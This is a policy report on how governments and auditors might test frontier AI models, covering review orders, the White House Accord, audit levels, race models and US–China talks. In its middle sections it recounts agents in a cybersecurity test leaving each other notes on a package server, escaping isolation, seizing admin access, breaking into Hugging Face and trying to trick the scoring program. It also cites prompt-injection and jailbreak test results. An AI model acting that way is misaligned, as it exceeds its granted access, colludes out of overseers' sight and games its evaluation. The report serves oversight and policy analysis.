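The workload described earlier was 20 tests a year, each taking 12 people a month. If half of the 28 technical staff the centre can afford run tests for ten months a year while the other half build new tests, the centre can finish roughly 11 or 12. Eight or nine models would reach the public untested, even if every developer obeyed the law. Companies would also have an incentive to release models close together, since an overloaded centre would miss more deadlines.

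Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days later. Under it, the government, like the aviation regulator, could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic repeated the idea in its statement on the June export order, but said the process should be set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

The power to block releases would not solve the centre's shortage of testers. If a model could not go on sale until the centre had finished testing it, the same eight or nine models would wait in a queue, including safe ones that hospitals or software companies might need. A deadline would limit the delay for developers and their customers, but it would put the public at risk if the centre had too few staff to finish testing in time. A reasonable compromise would keep the deadline but let the centre extend it once for a model that had already produced worrying results.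 Congress would still have to pay for more testers.

A test without a veto also has some value. Officials could cite a bad result as a reason not to buy the model, and victims could use it in court to show that the company knew about a danger. But OpenAI's blueprint leaves the rules on liability for later. It would also override state laws that address the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override those laws quickly, while the methods for the new federal tests take years to develop, so neither system might apply to developers in the meantime.

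### Do developers cooperate because they could be forced to?

Supporters of voluntary access can point to a good record. Developers kept giving the American centre early access after Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, when they faced no reporting rule. Britain's AISI can't compel anybody, yet it helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Companies get free expertise and can tell customers that outsiders have examined their products. Cooperation may also produce better information, because an engineer who trusts the testers can warn them about problems they wouldn't have thought to ask about.

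The events of 2026 fit the opposite view at least as well. OpenAI disliked the limits on GPT-5.6 but accepted them in the same month that Anthropic lost Fable. The September reports that both companies would withhold new models were about Britain, which has no comparable power over them. Fear may not explain the difference, since the companies also sell far more to American agencies and are based in the United States. The most likely explanation is that developers cooperate willingly when it is easy for them, and that the possibility of an order matters when a test threatens to delay an important product. Voluntary access is therefore least reliable for the models that governments most need to examine.

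But a threat encourages good behaviour only if it is predictable. If a developer can lose a model because of evidence it hasn't seen in writing, it cannot know what safeguards would have prevented the loss. Anthropic had let American and British officials test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the order came anyway. Despite the company's work on nuclear safeguards, the National Nuclear Security Administration also issued it stop-work orders after Trump's instruction in February.

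Better testers would make such decisions less arbitrary only if officials had to consider their advice, and in June nothing required officials to consider CAISI's. Governments need a way to act within hours, because a dangerous model can spread before a normal procedure is finished. An emergency order could take effect immediately but lapse after 14 days unless officials put their evidence in writing, show it to the developer and attach the testing centre's opinion. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to explain the order of 12 June by 26 June or let it lapse.

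## Can company controls and outside auditors do the state's work?

A government that is short of testers could leave most of the checking to AI companies and the auditors they hire. The United States has started down this road. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

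1. Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keeps them from hacking into systems.
2. Internal team: staff check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. External auditor: an outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. Board committee: independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

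On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. The companies will form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA (2026). The January date is only a target for the board committee, which the companies "will aim" to have meet by then.

The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. Each company also sets its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met weak standards. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the agreement has no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) adds that nobody has settled who pays the auditors, what they may see or whom they report to.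 The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

### Eight days behind the intruders

OpenAI already had something like all four layers in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had isolated test environments and security monitoring, staff who investigated alerts, and outside evaluators. Its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review afterwards, according to OpenAI (2026).

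The agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could download software from an internal package server. During earlier training runs, agents had found they could leave each other notes on that server and reach the internet through it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report.

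| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note asking for a missing file | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, one team noticed the notes and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | Investigated an alert, traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline, revoked credentials and resumed cyber tests |
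| 8 July | Found new ways to leave notes and reach the internet | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its servers | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Noticed unusual activity and began stopping the tests |

OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, eight days after the break-in began and almost eight weeks after one of its teams had first seen agents misusing the server. Hugging Face noticed sooner and announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, after which OpenAI asked it whether the attack had also affected OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

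OpenAI's main problem was that information did not reach the right people. The staff who handled the June alert knew that agents were using the server as a message board, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered action sooner. It also states that the safeguards it uses on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI had left them off to measure the models' full ability.

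The agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Six days on site

OpenAI let three outsiders examine what had happened. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days at the company and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

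They found that about 1,200 of the agents used the message board. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). OpenAI later found that its version of the scorer didn't run the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

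But OpenAI had limited the investigation to events from 7 to 13 July. That excluded the team's observation in May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the final week, when the agents turned to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could explain what the agents did much better than why managers had not stopped them. Because they had so much material, they also gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

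METR now wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

An ordinary test of the model would have revealed even less. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day the agents took over OpenAI's package server. OpenAI had given METR a version without safeguards and access to the model's raw chain of thought. But METR tested one model through an interface, while most of the trouble came from a model OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post.

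### What would an auditor have caught?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is right about one model but misleading about the company. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including unreleased models, computing hardware and the way managers make decisions. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far to trust an audit. Their costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026.

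| Level | What the auditor gets | Time and cost | What could still go undetected | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several versions of a model through an interface, and some internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice | Now |
| 2 | Partial access to the model's internals, incident and decision records, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Deliberate concealment, and problems outside the sample | Early to mid-2026 |
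| 3 | Full access, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Tamper-evident records, several independent teams and inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

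A level 1 auditor would probably have missed the trouble at OpenAI, but a level 2 auditor would have had a fair chance of finding it, because level 2 work includes interviewing staff and reading records of how problems were passed up to managers. That chance would have depended largely on which records the auditor chose. Reading a random tenth of the security alerts would have given the auditor a 10 percent chance of seeing the one from 27 June, while reading every alert about a model reaching a forbidden network would have made it certain.

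The auditor could also have found weaknesses before any agent exploited them. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for the package server. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An engineer reviewing the test in April might reasonably have asked whether a very persistent agent, given an impossible task, would misuse the shared credential.

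Continuous monitoring at level 3 might have raised the alarm within hours, but no auditor at any level could have ordered OpenAI to stop the test.

### Private auditors, public supervision

Brundage and colleagues think private organisations should do most audits. Governments struggle to hire and retain the experts they need and to keep up with new models, and a government that regulated the industry and also did all the auditing would hold a lot of power over it. But they reject a purely private system, and want the state to set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence and to punish negligent work. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the non-profit board that supervises the accountants of American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

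Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get some of this business. They do propose strict rules for themselves, including waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

The harder problem is who pays the auditors. Accounting firms failed to expose fraud at Enron and Wirecard, and the paper blames such failures partly on auditors' dependence on a few large clients for most of their income. AI auditors can hardly avoid this dependence, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and losing one client could close a small auditor. The paper would require someone other than the audited company to pay for level 3 audits. There is a good case for extending this requirement to level 2. One level 2 audit a year for each of five developers would cost about $5 million, which a levy on the developers could easily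 raise. A public body could then assign the auditors, so they would not need to please a developer to get next year's contract.

### Employee-level access

In a 12 September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. These "embedded evaluators" could follow a model through training instead of receiving it shortly before release.

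Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to what the company promised. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

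Anthropic's other evaluators have a more limited role. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

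OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November and said they supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently.
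- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour for six weeks, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

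These research projects are valuable, as is Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the question the Hugging Face incident raised. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves who is on the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they can talk to.

Employees may be reluctant to talk to auditors anyway. In October OpenAI fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an OpenAI engineer who doubts a test now has a reason not to tell an auditor.

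### Laws for auditors

A voluntary audit depends on the company's goodwill, and two states have turned to legislation. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of frontier developers. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, provided for auditors to enrol with a state agency and for the public to report misconduct by auditors.

Mandatory audits and the licensing of auditors depend on each other. If a law requires an audit but sets no standard for auditors, a company can hire the most agreeable one, and a register of honest auditors achieves little if developers don't have to let them in. Under the federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the American testing centre would license auditors and developers would have to hire one. The centre could revoke a licence, but its staff would need to be able to recognise a bad audit.

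Lawsuits are another way to get information. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawyers can demand documents and question employees under oath regardless of OpenAI's agreements with its assessors, but usually only after the damage is done.

### Boeing's own inspectors

American aviation has relied on delegation for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design, but the law lets it authorise the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. Boeing's engineers know a Boeing aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA could never employ enough people to repeat all their work. American airliners certified this way had an excellent safety record for a long time.

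Then two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited by a House committee, 39 percent of the responding employees who did delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure.

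Brundage and colleagues treat Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning against self-certification. AI auditors should do better than Boeing's inspectors in one respect, because they don't work for the company whose product they check. In other respects they are worse off. Boeing had to meet detailed legal standards, and the FAA could ground its aircraft. Aviation engineers also had decades of experience in using ground tests to predict how a wing would behave in flight, whereas AI evaluators have no such methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond its specific settings.

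The FAA's delegation failed when its own engineers did not understand a new feature well enough to question it. In 2020 Congress required the agency to approve the people who do delegated work and to examine the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating work on them. Almost everything in a frontier model is new, so a government that followed the same rule would delegate less of the work on AI than the FAA does on aircraft.

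### What to delegate

Private auditors can take over work that others can repeat and check. They can run established tests, reproduce a developer's own results, try to break into its networks and compare its written procedures with its records. The state should decide how much risk is acceptable, set the minimum standard and license the auditors. It also has to compel companies to produce evidence and handle tests that use secrets.

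To supervise auditors, officials need to be able to do the auditors' work themselves. In the earlier example, 20 tests a year each occupy 12 people for a month. If auditors ran all 20 and the government repeated four, it would need about five people to run tests instead of 24. It should still keep the other 24 people, who build tests, because officials who reused an auditor's questions would also repeat the auditor's mistakes. That makes 29 people, one more than the American centre can afford on its present budget. Delegation could therefore make the centre's job manageable, but only if the centre kept its most skilled staff.

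If an auditor got five of the 20 tests wrong, officials who repeated four at random would pick at least one of those five about 72 percent of the time. If the auditor got only one wrong, they would pick it 20 percent of the time. Spot checks will therefore often expose a careless auditor but usually miss a single mistake, so officials should always repeat the tests of the most dangerous models.

The state also needs a few investigators who can enter a company within days of an incident, with a legal right to see its records and question its staff. At OpenAI, such a team could have decided for itself whether to start with the events of July or May.

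## Does the pursuit of national advantage weaken shared safety?

A government that believes it is in a race may not want to spend time on testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this risk, in which several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and a ceiling, *μ*. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

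A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

### Two teams

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2, team B has 0.8, and both know this. If enmity is 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.4. B could match that score only by reducing its safety to 0.4, and its expected payoff from winning would be 0.4. But B also expects 0.4 if it lets A win, because A has an 80 percent chance of success and that success is worth 0.5 to B. B therefore gains nothing by reducing its safety, so A wins and the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

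When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises to 1, A's success is worth nothing to B, so B would take almost any risk to win. A then has to reduce its safety level to 0.4 to stay ahead, which raises the chance of disaster to 60 percent.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas, for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.5.

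| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Extra rivals raise the risk because they are likely to make the gap between the top two teams smaller. When nobody knows who is ahead, extra rivals also lower each team's chance of winning, so each has less reason to take precautions that matter only if it wins.

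Knowledge can raise the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to cut back on safety. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a moderate level of safety. But more knowledge doesn't always raise the risk. In the first row, the risk is slightly lower when teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own than when each team knows only its own.

### What the race model leaves out

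There is some evidence that people respond to pressures similar to those in the model, though they may not calculate as its teams do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose it, and players also reacted to their opponent's earlier moves. Behavior in a game is weak evidence of how a company's board or a president would act.

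The race in the model also ends only once, whereas frontier developers release new AI systems every few months, and a company that loses one round can win the next. The losers' precautions matter too, because a second-best system can still help a criminal. Harm can also occur when no one has won, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious team in the race could determine the outcome. It is hard to say how many teams there are. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but very few of them could afford to train a frontier model, so the relevant number is closer to the handful of leading developers.

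Some kinds of harm do not affect everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which the developer that ignores safety bears the risk alone. That fairly describes a company that loses customers because its chatbot leaked their data. A virus designed with an AI model's help would be much closer to the shared disaster that Armstrong and his co-authors had in mind. Competition therefore damages safety most where most of the victims are outsiders.

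Tests are one of the main ways for real developers to learn how dangerous a given level of safety is. The teams in the model already know this exactly, so the finding about knowledge may not count against publishing test results, even though those results show rivals how close they are.

### The case for a lead

The same formula supports the case for keeping the United States ahead. At an enmity of 1, doubling A's lead from 0.4 to 0.8 would let A double its safety level, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 percent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related argument in November, saying that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

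Anthropic used its lead to let selected organisations fix their software with Mythos first. It could wait because nobody else was about to release a similar model.

However, a country can be far ahead of its rivals while its leading company is barely ahead of domestic competitors. Suppose OpenAI is six months ahead of the best Chinese developer but only two weeks ahead of Anthropic. If OpenAI spends three months on extra safety work, the United States keeps its lead over China, but OpenAI loses its lead over Anthropic. Companies can therefore face intense pressure to cut corners even when their country has a large lead. That lead would provide time for safety work only if the government made all the leading American companies wait, or if the companies agreed to do so.

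Safety can also be profitable. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that share a market in proportion to their speed, but customers may discover that one of them has ignored safety and abandon its product. If ignoring safety made a developer 1.5 times as fast, it would get 60 percent of the market against one careful rival, instead of 50. It would still do better to be careful if the chance of discovery were above about 17 percent, leaving aside the cost of the precautions and the risk of disaster. Publishing tests by an independent body raises that chance and so makes caution more profitable. Secret tests have much less effect because customers don't learn the results.

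### How much time would the lead buy?

AISI put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models at cyber tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The two figures are similar, but AISI's covers only cyber ability and the other is a rough estimate from a year earlier. The gap in chipmaking may be much wider. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips.

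A lead of about six months is long enough for a thorough test before release but far too short for some of the slowdowns proposed in September 2026. In the essay where he proposed embedded evaluators, Dario Amodei also called for the industry to coordinate the pace of frontier development and for countries to cooperate on it. The usual objection is that a company that slows down will lose to one that doesn't.

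Gan (2026) tried to quantify this objection in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He modelled three companies during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating the work of AI engineers to outperforming human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months. If a common rule limits how much computing each may use for research, it lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one company slows down, the others slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost.

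These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and repeated the analysis with 25 percent. He also set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing on research, which partly explains why competition matters so much in his results. The comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful than the percentages.

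Even so, the common rule adds 51 months to the takeoff, which is too long for a national lead to cover. If the rule bound only American companies and their lead was six months, the delay would be more than eight times as long as the lead. A slowdown of that length would have to include China.

Gan also found that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it requires controls and audits but lets each company decide how fast to go. Extra safety work helps a little. If every company had to use 25 percent of its computing for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent.

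In one of his cases, national advantage and safety conflict directly. If every company immediately published its discoveries about making AI more capable, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated, but Chinese developers could read those discoveries too.

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, propose ending the race by treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitors those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. They acknowledge that this would give up the American lead, that inspections might expose secrets and that the political will doesn't exist. The proposal is useful mainly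 for showing what a verified halt would require. Even the much more modest review period in Trump's June order was hard to agree on.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026 but postponed it a few hours before the ceremony. Politico published the draft the next day. CyberScoop, citing several sources, reported that the draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before public release. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

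There is little doubt that the signed order shortened the review. LaCasse, a staff writer at the International Association of Privacy Professionals, found that the order "virtually mirrors" the draft, with the shorter review as the only significant exception. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, an account reposted by the University of Georgia and based on two officials familiar with the matter, also describes few other substantive changes.

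The reason for the change is less certain. Explaining the postponement, Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to Quaggin in the South China Morning Post. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that David Sacks, then his AI adviser, had warned him the night before that a federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge.

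But Sacks also raised the industry's fear that a voluntary review would one day become compulsory. According to other reports, the signing was postponed because chief executives couldn't come to the ceremony. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that some people in the industry wanted a review as short as 14 days. They had commercial reasons to want a short review whatever China did. Trump's remark explains why he didn't sign in May, but no public record shows that he or his advisers chose 30 days because of China.

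The competitive argument for the shorter period is also weaker than it sounds, because only the release has to wait. If the American lead is four to seven months, a 90-day wait would take up 43 to 75 percent of it, compared with 14 to 25 percent for a 30-day wait. But during either wait, the developer can continue its research, train the next model and use the new one internally.

A company that waits for a voluntary review may lose customers, most likely to an American competitor that skipped it. A compulsory review of the same length would put all American developers in the same position. It would still give Chinese companies a little more time to sell their products, and software makers would get the best American tools for finding flaws a little later. A 30-day review would reduce these drawbacks compared with a 90-day one, but testers would have 60 fewer days to find a danger.

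### What can rivals tell each other?

A country that learns how to prevent an AI accident has a reason to tell its rivals, because an accident in Shanghai could spread to computers in Chicago. But some safety knowledge would also help a rival build better AI or break into computer systems.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. Verification means checking that the other side is keeping a promise, such as a limit on training. A shared protocol could be an agreed procedure for running a test.

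The table applies their three questions to four kinds of safety knowledge that governments and companies already have.

| Knowledge | How sharing could help a rival | What is reasonable to share |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | They may reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed, or what an unreleased model can do | The cause and the control that failed, once the flaw is fixed |
| Evaluation methods | A developer can train its models on the test tasks | Procedures and statistics, but not the tasks |
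| Safeguards | Attackers can study how to get round them | General designs, and evidence of how well they work |
| Security techniques | The rival's systems become harder to spy on | Basic standards that security companies already publish |

Incident reports are the easiest safety information to share. If OpenAI told Chinese developers that its agents had used a package server to leave each other notes, those developers could check their own servers but would learn nothing about how to train a better model. Much of what AISI has learned about catching models that cheat on tests would likewise help other developers check their models without showing them how to train better ones.

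Sharing the test tasks themselves carries a risk, because a network built to measure how well an AI model attacks companies can also be used to train a model to attack them. Officials could describe how they score such a test without sharing the network.

Safeguards mostly protect everyone, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants AI to help terrorists make a virus. But a government can adapt a classifier that recognises questions about nerve gas to recognise questions about a banned political party. Sharing the list of weapons topics is also risky, because it could show which steps experts consider important. Even the list Anthropic received left out the National Nuclear Security Administration's most sensitive material.

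Security techniques are the hardest to judge. If a Chinese company protects its model weights better, criminals are less likely to steal them, but American spies are also less likely to succeed. This tradeoff matters less for the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

### Testing with allies

Allies have fewer reasons to avoid working together on safety. The American and British AI safety institutes signed an agreement on joint work in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. That November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. The network's ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In an early exercise, several of them tested Meta's Llama 3.1 to see how closely different teams' results agreed.

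A joint test is useful even when the participants have equal access to the model. If one team's mistake makes a model look harmless, another team may notice. Countries that use similar methods can also rely on each other's results instead of repeating the work.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from theirs. The network can't require a developer to provide a model, and China does not belong to it.

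Some Chinese researchers want similar cooperation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, calls on countries to coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the results. Contributors came from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as well as European organisations. The report doesn't represent the Chinese government's position.

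### Are tests of Chinese models safety work?

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In prompt injection tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

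CAISI also compared the models' prices and measured how often they repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

The hijacking test is safety work, because a company in any country that wants to connect an agent to its email needs to know how easily a stranger could take control of the agent. The jailbreak result is less informative, since DeepSeek publishes its weights and a determined user can remove the safeguards anyway. The price comparison helps buyers but has nothing to do with safety, and Lutnick used the whole evaluation as an advertisement.

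The test of political claims falls in between. A government can reasonably want to know whether a popular foreign model spreads propaganda. But a test for Chinese propaganda alone can't show whether American models have political biases.

A test can serve both safety and competition, so the best way to judge the centre's work is by whether it treats American and Chinese models equally. In 2025 it published scores for both countries' models, which let readers compare them. Since the administration halted publication in June 2026, the centre has informed the public about a Chinese model's abilities, through its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI, but not about those of the newest American models. Foreign readers will be tempted to dismiss the results as trade policy, even if every number is correct.

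AISI's involvement weakens that accusation, because the institute also publishes unflattering results about American models. The American centre could answer it on its own by running the same tests on both countries' leading models and publishing the scores on the same day.

### From Woodside to Shenzhen

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in Woodside, California, in 2023. When officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls on chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". In November 2024 the two countries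 nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals. After that, things moved faster:

- May 2026: during Trump's visit to China, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
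- 20 September: Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) relays a Reuters report that they did not discuss American export controls on advanced chips.
- 25 September: after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that one says "SI" and the other "AI".
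- 19 November: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

The Shenzhen understanding is fragile. It does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese state media reported only Xi's more general remark that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained what counts as a major action, how much a human must do or how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

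Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. It had not yet taken place on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Published accounts of the Shenzhen summit don't make clear whether officials also held that round. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share good practice on pre-release testing of advanced models, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

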